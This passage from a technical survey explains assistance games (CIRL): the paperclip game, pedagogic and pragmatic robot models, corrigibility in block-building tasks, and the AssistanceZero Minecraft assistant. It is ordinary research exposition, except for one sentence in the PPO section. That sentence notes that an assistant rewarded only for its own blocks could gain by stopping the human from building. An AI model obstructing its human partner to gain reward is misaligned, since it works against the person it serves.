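Each state of this POMDP combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| states. If the counter can hold zero, one or two units of each of the three ingredients, it has 27 possible states, so with two meals the coordinator's problem has 54. In a general game of this kind, the hidden state would also have to include each player's history of observations.

In any POMDP, a decision-maker with the right belief about the hidden state can act optimally without remembering how they arrived at it. The coordinator sees the counter, so it is uncertain only about θ, and its belief about θ is the same as the robot's. So some optimal pair of policies uses only the current state and the robot's belief, plus θ itself in the human's case. The human can work out the robot's belief because they have seen the same evidence. A robot that is 90 per cent sure the human wants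 soup does not have to remember which ingredients led it to that belief.

One reviewer, whose comments NIPS (2016) published alongside the paper, thought this proof was either wrong or unclear because the robot had to imitate a coordinator whose instructions include a rule for the human. But the robot can work out the whole instruction and carry out only its own half, while the human does the same with the other half. Hadfield-Menell (2021) sets out the argument in this form in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*.

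*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that how strongly an action counts as evidence depends on the human's whole policy. Suppose the human prepares bread first. If the human follows the coordinator's rule above, the robot can be certain that the goal is a sandwich. If the human instead picks at random from the units the recipe needs, they will pick bread first two times in three for a sandwich and one time in four for soup, so the robot should be only 73 per cent sure.

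The reduced problem is still hard because the coordinator has to choose among rules as well as actions. With four human actions, there are 16 possible rules for two meals and more than a million for ten.

### Paperclips and staples

Because the human is a player, the theory can ask whether doing the task well is the best thing for the human to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it sometimes isn't, using a game with only two moves. The human makes two items of office supplies while the robot watches, and then the robot makes a much larger batch. Writing the number of paperclips first and staples second, the human can make (0,2), (1,1) or (2,0), and the robot can make (0,90), (50,50) or (90,0). The reward is

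θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

where θ is between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely at the start. A human with θ = 0.2 values a paperclip at 0.2 and a staple at 0.8.

Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot can choose its move by averaging its belief about θ and acting as if the average, m, were the true value. Its three options are worth 90(1 − m), 50 and 90m. Making 50 of each is best when m is between 4/9 and 5/9 (roughly 0.44 to 0.56).

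Now suppose the human is a pure expert, who maximises the reward from their own two items and ignores the robot. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. The expert makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. They make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, where all three options tie.

A robot that expects an expert will therefore take (0,2) to mean that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it responds to (2,0) by making 90 paperclips. It takes (1,1) to mean that θ is 0.5, and makes 50 of each.

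A human who knows that the robot will respond in this way is really choosing between three totals:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total | Value | Value if θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | (0,90) | (0,92) | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| (1,1) | (50,50) | (51,51) | 51 | 51 |
| (2,0) | (90,0) | (92,0) | 92θ | 45.08 |

The mixture is worth more than all staples when 51 is greater than 92(1 − θ), or when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). It is worth more than all paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). The human should therefore make one of each for every θ from 41/92 to 51/92, while the pure expert does so only at 0.5. At θ = 0.49, making one of each loses the human 0.02 on their own two items, but it makes the robot's batch worth 50 instead of 45.9.

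The robot has no reason to change its responses when the human starts doing this. It now takes (1,1) to mean that θ is in the middle range, but its average is still 0.5. After (0,2) the average falls to about 0.22, and 90 staples are still the best choice. Each player's policy is therefore a best response to the other's.

The benefit in this game is small because expert behaviour already works well for anyone with a clear preference. Averaged over all values of θ, the total reward rises from 69 to about 69.3. The example proves that expert demonstrations are not always optimal, but it gives no reason to think the loss from using them is usually large.

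One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether the result depends on giving the human and the robot different options, and in this game it does. If the robot could make only the same three pairs of items as the human, it would do best to copy the expert, and the human would have no reason to depart from the expert's behavior. But the robot can make either 100 mixed items or only 90 of one kind, and the expert's own work gives it too little information to choose between them.

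### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the human and the robot could make the same moves. In the first half of each run, a simulated human steered the robot around a grid, starting from the middle. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The reward depended on how close the robot was to certain points. Both players knew where the points were, but only the human knew θ, which gave each point a weight between −1 and 1. The robot inferred the weights with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi drivers.

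The researchers compared two ways of steering. The expert collected as much reward as possible, which in their illustration meant going straight to the best spot and staying there. The robot learned where that spot was and little else. The instructive human chose the path with the highest value of

reward along the path − η × (difference in feature totals)²

The second term compares the path's feature totals with the average totals the robot would expect from someone with the true θ. The number η sets how much reward the human will give up to make the two match. In the same illustration, the instructive human visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate of the whole map improved.

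The experiment used 500 random sets of weights with three features and 500 with ten, and tested both ways of steering on each set. The main measure was regret, the reward that the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. The others were the difference between the paths that the estimated and true rewards predict, measured by a quantity called KL divergence, and the distance between the two rewards themselves. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages, where lower is better:

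| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in predicted paths | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive steering was better on every measure, and the reduction in regret was far larger than any improvement in the paperclip game. With ten features, the inferred reward was almost as far from the true reward as after an expert demonstration, but regret was nearly three quarters lower. The robot had evidently learned the parts of the reward that affected its decisions.

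A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, using a parameter that works like β in the cupboard example. Regret was lowest when the robot expected moderately noisy behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the human's path, and one that expects perfectly rational behaviour can't distinguish between values of θ that have the same best path. When the robot expects some noise, the human can choose a path that fits one value of θ better than the others.

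In both experiments, the "human" was an algorithm that knew the exact weights and how the robot would learn from its path, so the results show what good teaching could achieve, not whether people teach this way. The comparison may also be unfair to the expert. Another NIPS reviewer asked whether the results might come from allowing only one demonstration. An expert who started from several places might have visited more of the good spots without trying to teach, but the experiment did not test this.

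### A human who does not know θ

CIRL assumes that the human knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell discusses two ways to interpret θ. If θ describes what would really be good for a person overall, it may well be constant, but the person probably does not fully know it, and their behaviour may relate to it in complicated ways. If θ describes what the person wants today, they are more likely to know it and act on it, but it will change.

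*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who is still learning what they like. In each round, the human asks for an option, the robot provides that option or another one, and the human sees how good it was. The robot sees only the requests. For example, someone who has never tried coffee or tea might get a bad first coffee and ask for tea from then on. A robot that assumes people know what they want will provide whatever they ask for most often. The paper proves that such a pair can get permanently stuck on the worse option, so this person may be given tea forever even if they would have preferred coffee.

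They also show that a robot can avoid the trap by occasionally providing each of the options, less and less often over time, and otherwise providing the one the person requests most often. This works as long as the person most often requests whatever has been best on average so far. The robot helps the person discover a preference before it tries to learn it. No solution to the original game would do this, because the human in that game already knows what they prefer.

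The game also assumes that both players know P₀, the starting odds on each value of θ. A NIPS reviewer found this strange and suggested treating P₀ as the robot's initial belief. But the human needs to know that belief to teach well. Teaching can correct starting odds that are somewhat wrong, but it can't correct for a true θ that is missing from Θ, the set of values the robot considers. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a website that measures how much people engage with it but has no measure of how much they regret doing so.

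### Agreeing on what actions mean

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. The optimal pair of policies is the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. The calculation assumes that both players can be programmed, which the researchers call "clearly infeasible in reality".

In the paperclip game, the human and the robot can lose most of the value if they follow different conventions. Suppose both follow a reversed convention, in which the human makes two paperclips to ask for staples. If θ = 0.2, the human makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 staples, and the total is worth 72.4. That is only slightly less than the 73.6 they would get under the ordinary convention, and neither player can do better by changing alone, so the reversed convention is stable too. But if the human follows the ordinary convention and the robot follows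 the reversed one, the human makes two staples, the robot makes 90 paperclips, and the total is worth 19.6.

People are unlikely to choose the reversed convention here, because making staples is the obvious way to ask for staples. In other games, nothing favours one convention over another. Hadfield-Menell describes a human who can choose between two equally good routes and uses the choice to tell the robot whether lava is good or bad. The human could use either route for either message, so there are two optimal pairs of policies, which lead the robot to opposite conclusions from the same route. A robot that learns by watching people do what they want is less prone to this kind of mistake, but it also receives less information.

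If the players cannot agree beforehand, they may be able to learn to coordinate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with many short rounds. In each round, the human sees θ, which may have changed since the last round, and acts, and then the assistant responds. The human's algorithm works out good policies for both players and changes them only rarely. For each human action, the assistant separately tracks which responses have recently produced high rewards. Over time, the players' average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same.

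This removes the need for an agreement but adds two requirements. The assistant has to see the reward after every round, unlike the robot in the original game, so a cook would have to rate each dinner. The human also has to follow an algorithm that keeps their policy steady long enough for the assistant to adapt.

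## Teaching the robot, and reading actions as teaching

When a human and a robot have not agreed on what each action means, they can start working it out from what the human would do alone. A cook with no helper walks to the pasta cupboard because the pasta is there. Once a robot is watching, both can work out what that walk would suggest to an onlooker, and the cook can choose where to walk accordingly. Cognitive scientists explain human teaching in much the same way, and robotics researchers have borrowed the idea for assistance games.

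### Four levels of reasoning

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed. It watches a person walk to a place that both routes reach equally well, and we can suppose that it starts with even odds. The reasoning then builds up as follows:

1. A literal human ignores the robot. If the grass is allowed, she takes either route with equal probability. If it is forbidden, she takes the pavement.
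2. A literal robot assumes that it is watching a literal human. If she takes the pavement, Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for "forbidden" and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "allowed", so the robot is 67 per cent sure that the grass is forbidden.
3. A pedagogic human anticipates the literal robot. If the grass is allowed, taking the pavement would mislead the robot, so she always walks on the grass.
4. A pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching a pedagogic human. If she takes the pavement, it is certain that the grass is forbidden, because otherwise she would have walked on it.

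The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a friend who says they ate some of the pizza in the fridge. You infer there is pizza left, because a friend who had eaten it all would have said so. The pragmatic robot likewise learns from what the person could have done but did not.

### Soup or salad

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) apply this reasoning to CIRL. They look for a human policy and a robot policy that already fit each other, instead of working through the levels one at a time. They model the human as Boltzmann-rational, like the cook in the cupboard example.

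Here, the value of an action, Q, is the total reward the pair can expect after it. The value of the cook's step depended only on how it advanced the cook's own task, but Q also includes the action's effect on the robot's belief, and therefore on the robot's later help. The robot interprets the human's actions by using Q in the Boltzmann formula. This makes the definition circular, because Q depends on how the robot updates its belief, and the update depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues solve this by working backwards from the end of the task and finding, at each step, values and updates that are consistent with each other.

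In their cooking example, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both meals need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs chopped spinach, while soup needs the tomatoes puréed, which only the robot can do. On the second turn, the human waits. A literal robot does not infer from this that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot, seeing the same actions, reasons that she would have chopped spinach on that turn if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

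Fisac and colleagues also ran a version with four recipes, in which the robot started with equal odds on each. They compared their solution with standard inverse reinforcement learning, where the human acts as an expert and the robot reads her literally. The table gives the share of meals that came out right:

| Human | Literal pair | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
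| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but the simulated human behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot expected. Two programmed agents can meet this condition. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), an artificial teacher picks demonstrations by checking which goal it would infer from them if it were the learner, and the learner practises inferring its own goals from its own movements. People are less predictable. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) classifies the ways people teach robots, and one of them is to stand back deliberately to make the robot more independent or to test what it has learned. A robot that took such a pause as a sign that the person wants soup would misread the person.

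### The ceiling on a literal robot's belief

Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a literal robot can be impossible to correct even in a very simple task. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human adds one block before the robot adds the last. One shape needs both new blocks at the side. The other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns the pair 1 point and each wrong one costs a point:

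| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward if the goal is two side blocks | Reward if the goal is the L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the human places a block at the side. A perfectly rational literal human always does this if she wants two side blocks. If she wants the L, she does it half the time, because she can place the two blocks in either order. If the robot's initial belief in the two-sided shape is b, Bayes' rule gives

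b ÷ (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the L. If the human starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the L and puts its block at the side, which also completes it. Whenever b is below one third, the literal robot's belief stays below one half, and the human can do nothing to get the two-sided shape. Assuming she is more rational does not help, since the formula already assumes perfect rationality.

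A pedagogic human considers how the literal robot will respond, and Lazarski and Fisac assume that this imagined robot sometimes makes mistakes. If b = 0.2 and the imagined robot has β = 1, it completes the L 66 per cent of the time after a side block and 88 per cent after a top block. A person who wants the L therefore expects 1.32 points from starting at the side and 1.76 from starting on top. A person who wants two side blocks expects 0.68 points from starting at the side and −0.24 from starting on top. The person who wants the L should now start on top and the person who wants two side blocks should start at the side, whereas the literal human who wanted the L was indifferent.

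A pragmatic robot can use this difference. After a side block, its belief in the two-sided shape rises from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent if the human's β is 5, and to 95 per cent if it is 10. This belief approaches certainty as the human becomes more rational, whatever its initial value.

This depends on the imagined robot's mistakes. If that robot always chose its best response, a person who wanted the L would get 2 points from either first move, and a person who wanted two side blocks would get 0 from either, so neither would have a reason to signal. If the robot rarely made mistakes, the reason to signal would be weak. With β = 10 for the imagined robot, starting on top is worth 0.0025 points more to someone who wants the L, and her own β would have to be about 860 for her to choose it nine times in ten. Lazarski and Fisac point out this weakness themselves.

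Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in games they call action-separable, where no two goals share a best first move for the pedagogic human and signalling doesn't reduce the human's reward. In these games, the pair does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The paperclip game fails both conditions, because it has only three moves for a whole range of θ and sending the right message can slightly reduce the human's reward. The proof also takes the limit in which both players are perfectly rational. They tested the method on the block task by calculation, without human participants.

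### How people teach by showing

People change their behaviour when they teach. Someone teaching a beginner to cook chicken may deliberately wash their hands where the beginner can see it. Ho, Littman and colleagues measured this kind of change in two online experiments with 60 people each, reported in *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented in 2016).

In the first experiment, people moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, approaching from one direction made the destination clearer before they arrived. Those teaching a partner chose that direction in an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials, even though arriving at a goal was enough to show which one it was. The others chose it in an average of 1.1.

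The second experiment used a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the yellow tile earned 10 points and ended the round. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or subtract 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Each participant played a round with every reward function and knew which colours were safe. One group only had to collect points. The other group also earned whatever a learner would score on a different grid after watching them. After the researchers removed two people with missing data, 29 remained in each group.

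The teaching group visited a greater variety of safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth over them. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. The groups earned about the same number of points, partly because extra steps on safe tiles did not lose them any points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the true rewards better from the teaching group even though it took every path literally, so a robot can benefit from teaching without recognising it.

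### Why a literal robot may be safer

A pragmatic robot makes stronger inferences, but these can be wrong if the person is not teaching. For example, if the grass is allowed and a literal human happens to take the pavement, the pragmatic robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. Milli and Dragan prove that pairing a pragmatic robot with a literal human is at least as harmful as pairing a literal robot with a pedagogic human.

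To see how the proof works, suppose the robot earns 1 point for a correct decision about the grass and loses 2 for a wrong one, or can ask the person and earn 0.5. After seeing someone take the pavement, a literal robot would expect 0.67 × 1 − 0.33 × 2 = 0 from acting on its belief, so it asks. A pragmatic robot is certain, so it never asks. The average scores are:

| Human | Robot | If the grass is allowed | If it is forbidden | Average |
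|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan show that the pairs come in this order, possibly with ties, in every game where human and robot receive the same reward. The proof has three steps:

- The pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot improve the score.
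- The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. This is part of the definition, and it doesn't require her to teach perfectly.
- The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic robot cannot improve the score.

The theorem guarantees that the literal robot has the better worst case, but which robot scores higher on average depends on what share of people are pedagogic. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot scores higher on average if more than 60 per cent are.

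Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment, counting how often each robot's best guess among the eight reward functions was correct. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. When both robots watched people who were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is best read as finding no benefit from pragmatic interpretation, even where it should have helped most.

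One reason is that some people told to teach did not behave like the pedagogic model. It was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of people who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70 per cent of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. A drop of this size would still have left the pragmatic robot more accurate than the literal one, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

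A half-and-half mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions much better than either did alone, but a pragmatic robot that used a mixture was no better at inferring the reward. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small example, which we adapt to the kitchen. Three cooks want pasta, and two of them go to the pasta cupboard while one fills a pan. Six want rice, and two of them fill a pan while four go to the rice cupboard. An accurate model predicts that a third of each group will fill a pan, so a robot that starts with even odds on pasta and rice learns nothing from seeing someone do it. A model that wrongly predicts that two thirds of the rice cooks will fill a pan makes the robot lean towards rice, which is right two times out of three. The wrong model does better here because it compensates for the robot's even starting odds, which were also wrong, since twice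 as many cooks wanted rice.

### Is a more responsive robot worth the risk?

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This gives people more control over the outcome and makes the robot less likely to persist in an overconfident guess.

The theorem still holds in their own block game. Suppose the human is literal and really wants the two-sided shape 20 per cent of the time (b = 0.2). The literal robot always builds the L, so it earns 2 points 80 per cent of the time and averages 1.6. The pragmatic robot always builds the two-sided shape when it is wanted, but it gets the L wrong whenever the human starts at the side, so it averages 1.2. The pragmatic robot averages 0.4 points less because it also responds to choices that the human did not mean as signals.

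The comparison changes if the robot's starting odds are wrong. If people want the two-sided shape half the time but the robot still starts with odds of 20 per cent, the literal robot averages 1 point and the pragmatic robot averages 1.5. Milli and Dragan's proof does not cover this case, because a robot with the wrong odds no longer gives its best response to the literal human.

The theorem also does not account for what people learn from a failure. Someone who wanted an L and got the other shape can start on top next time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the L, but someone who wanted the two-sided shape from a literal robot with a low b has no better move to learn. Lazarski and Fisac therefore have a good argument for using a pragmatic robot when people will use it repeatedly or when its starting odds are unreliable. They do not show that a pragmatic robot will understand a new user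 better, and the human data suggest that it may not.

A more general theory also gives only partial reassurance. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats teaching and learning as two sides of one optimisation problem, and shows that many models of teaching, conversation and value alignment are special cases or approximations of it. In the simplest case, the teacher and learner take turns adjusting their probabilities to each other. In the grass example, this moves the belief that the pavement means "forbidden" from 2/3 to 4/5, then 6/7, and eventually towards 1. The paper proves that if the two sides continue this process to the end, small differences in their assumptions lead to only small differences in the result. Robotics models usually stop after one or two rounds, which makes them much more sensitive to errors about the other side.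 The theory also assumes that both sides are trying to communicate, and a robot often cannot know whether a person is.

A robot could try to infer whether someone is teaching. *Communication in Action* includes a simulated observer that does this, and it rated the teaching group's paths as more deliberately informative than the other group's. People seem to cope well when unsure whether someone is teaching. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the coloured-tile paths to new participants and asked which colours were safe. Watching a path from the teaching group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. Telling observers that the person was trying to teach them multiplied the odds by about 1.14, with no clear sign that the benefit disappeared when the claim was false. The instruction may just have made people pay closer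 attention, but those who were wrongly told this did not show the harm that the same mistake caused the pragmatic robot.

Milli and Dragan instead suggest building robots that are easier for people to teach. A simpler robot might do better than a sophisticated one if people can predict what it will learn from them.

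## Computing a helpful policy and modelling the human

The games described so far have only a few possible goals, such as two block shapes or four recipes. A robot in a home or workshop faces far more, and the computation needed to solve an assistance game grows very quickly with the number of possible values of θ.

Part of the difficulty affects every POMDP. A robot that will learn more later has to compare conditional plans rather than fixed sequences of actions. Each plan names an action and then a follow-up for each action the human might take. In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, each player has four possible actions, so the robot has 4 plans for one step, 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 for two steps, and more than four trillion for three. Solvers discard a plan when other plans do at least as well at every belief, but they still have to generate a great many.

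The count is much higher for the coordinator that turns the game into a POMDP, since it has |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| choices at every step. Even with two meals, it has 64 choices per step and about a billion two-step plans.

The problem becomes even larger if the human is also uncertain. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a project in which the hidden information was all of the human's beliefs rather than a few reward parameters. Finding the robot's best policy was the project's first serious obstacle.

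### Working out the human's move for her

Malik and colleagues found in 2018 that a solver can ignore nearly all of the coordinator's rules. The human knows θ and sees the counter, so once the robot's plan is fixed, she can work out what each of her actions would lead to. The solver can do the same calculation and keep only her best action.

Suppose the human and the robot have two moves each. The robot plans to prepare bread first. It will then prepare meat if she prepared tomatoes or bread, prepare bread if she prepared meat, and do nothing if she did nothing. If she wants soup, she must prepare tomatoes first. If she wants a sandwich, she can start with either bread or meat. To find this, the solver checks four actions for each of two meals, a total of eight small calculations. With ten meals it would need 40, whereas the coordinator would have to consider more than a million rules.

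The usual method for POMDPs starts at the last step and works backwards, using a formula called the Bellman update to value each plan. The modified update is

value of a plan = reward now + γ × the highest expected value, over the human's actions, of the robot's follow-up

Malik and colleagues prove that this still finds the best pair of policies and reduces the computation in each backward step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved the game with six, still a small number, in about 0.3 seconds.

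The update also works for an imperfect human, as long as her choices depend on the values of her actions, as they do in the Boltzmann model. The solver replaces the highest value with the average value of her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one.

Malik and colleagues used this to test what happens when the robot has the wrong model of the human. They simulated pedagogic and literal humans, each in a perfectly rational and a noisy version, and paired each of the four with four robots, one built for each type of human. The human's behaviour affected the results much more than which human the robot was built for. Pairs with a pedagogic human prepared the right meal 94 per cent of the time if she was rational and 91 per cent if she was noisy. With a literal human, the figures were 70 and 41 per cent. Averaged over the four humans, three of the robots scored about 76 per cent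 and the fourth, built for noisy literal humans, scored 66 per cent.

They also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with a virtual pragmatic robot and a virtual literal one. The pragmatic robot's overall advantage was not statistically significant, but it did significantly better when there were five possible recipes, and ten of the 12 people preferred it. This is more encouraging than Milli and Dragan's result with the coloured tiles, but each person made only one attempt with each robot at five recipes. The participants also knew which robot expected to be taught.

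Choosing both policies together remains hard even in one-round games. With ten meals and four actions each for the human and the robot, there are about 268 million pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching through them by exploiting diminishing returns. The robot's policy works like a menu that pairs each human action with the robot's response. An extra item never makes the human worse off, but it helps less when the menu already has many good ones. Efficient algorithms for problems of this kind provide the 63 per cent guarantee. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an exact solution, but only for its special class of games.

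### Fixing the human and solving for the robot

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues take the human's policy as given and look for the robot's best response to it, instead of searching for the best pair of policies. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that this turns the game back into an ordinary POMDP, much like the one Fern and colleagues used. Shah credits Fern and colleagues on the podcast TalkRL.

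This simplification fixes the human's policy, so she can still teach but cannot change how she teaches when the robot changes. The robot's designer also has to supply that policy, and if it is unrealistic, the robot may be useless to real people.

The robot still learns and acts within a single plan, which Shah considers the main attraction. On TalkRL he describes a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. It can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. A system that must finish learning the reward before it acts cannot form this plan, because it can no longer ask once it starts baking.

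A robot that plans and learns at the same time also avoids asking Alice irrelevant questions. Her reward function covers where she would hide if Martians landed, but the robot has no reason to ask about that unless a landing looks likely. The robot can also use what it learns straight away. If Alice starts collecting ingredients while the robot is loading the dishwasher, it can fetch the mixing bowl for her.

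Shah says the paper deals with optimal agents and does not cover how to compute them. Neural networks were one way to approximate them. According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), networks that Woodward and colleagues trained on an assistance game learned to share information, seek it and answer questions. But experiments of this period typically had around ten possible values of θ or fewer.

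### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a simulated version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human has to build a particular house and sees it as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees the blocks and the human's actions, but not the blueprint. Either player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. People had built the houses in an earlier study, and the tests used houses that were not in the training set. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

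Both players receive 1 point for a correct block and lose 1 for a mistake. Some help, such as digging out the foundation once the human has outlined it, requires little knowledge of the goal, but helping with the final decorations requires much more.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that tries actions and makes the successful ones more likely. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but it built almost nothing as an assistant that had to guess the plan. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a space should hold a brick, and that otherwise the space should stay empty. Placing a brick earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and doing nothing earns 0. Most guesses are bad early in training, so the assistant usually scores better by leaving the blocks alone. The researchers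 think PPO settled on doing nothing before it could learn to guess better. The reward also depends on the human's actions, which makes it hard for the assistant to tell what its own actions achieved.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and encouraging it to place correct ones, helped slightly. But this changes the game, because the assistant could gain by stopping the human from building so it can place the blocks itself.

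### How AssistanceZero works

Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. In Go the program knows the rules, so it can work out what follows from each move. An assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor how many points a block will earn, so its network has to predict both. From the history of the game so far, the network produces four outputs:

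- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- for every space in the grid, a probability for each type of block that the goal might have there;
- a probability for each action the human might take next.

The third output replaces the belief over θ. It gives the probability of each of ten block types (including air) in each of 1,100 spaces. That takes only 11,000 probabilities, whereas 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses are too many to list and update with Bayes' rule. These probabilities are enough to score a move because the points add up block by block. They would not be enough if the value of one choice depended on another, as in a dinner where the sauce is only good if it matches the pasta.

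The assistant then simulates possible futures with a method called Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Choose an assistant action that has a high estimated value, or that the network favours and the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw a human action from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the new state, and estimate the reward from the block probabilities.
4. Continue until the simulation reaches a situation that the search has not seen before, and ask the network how much reward will follow.
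5. Use the result to update the value of every action on the way there, and start again.

In training, the assistant ran 100 of these simulations before each move and favoured the actions that the search had tried most often. The network then learned to choose actions as the search did, and to predict the rewards, the human's actions and the house. It could learn to predict the house because the simulator contains the blueprint, which provides the correct answer to train on. A robot learning in someone's kitchen would have no equivalent of the blueprint.

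The next table shows the results with a simulated human who had learned to build by imitating people:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human about a fifth of the work, and more of the house got built. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose alone. The search therefore mattered for training, and the comparison with PPO does not depend on extra computation during the test. In a separate test, a version of the network without memory contributed nothing.

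### Choosing a human model

All of this training depends on the simulated human, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways to model one. Two models were trained to earn as much reward as possible, and one of those approximates the Boltzmann-rational human. Three imitated recordings of five people, who built 18 houses between them, half alone and half with an expert helper. The last three used piKL, a method that combines imitation with tree search. They look ahead for rewarding actions but favour those a person would be likely to take.

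The table shows the two reward-maximising models and the versions of the others that learned from all the recordings. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, and lower is better:

| Human model | Prediction error | Built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly Boltzmann-rational) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
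| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models predicted people badly and built far too fast, which is a concern for the theory in earlier sections, since much of it assumes Boltzmann-rational humans. The imitation model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate and lead it into situations the recordings do not cover. Adding search made its predictions slightly worse but brought its speed close to that of real people. The speeds match partly because the researchers tuned how strongly the model pursues reward and chose a setting that builds at a human pace.

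They also trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. Imitation with search generally produced the best assistants, and the reward-maximising models produced the worst. The most accurate predictor was therefore not the best model to train with, which is similar to what Milli and Dragan found with their mixed model of teachers.

### What happened with real people

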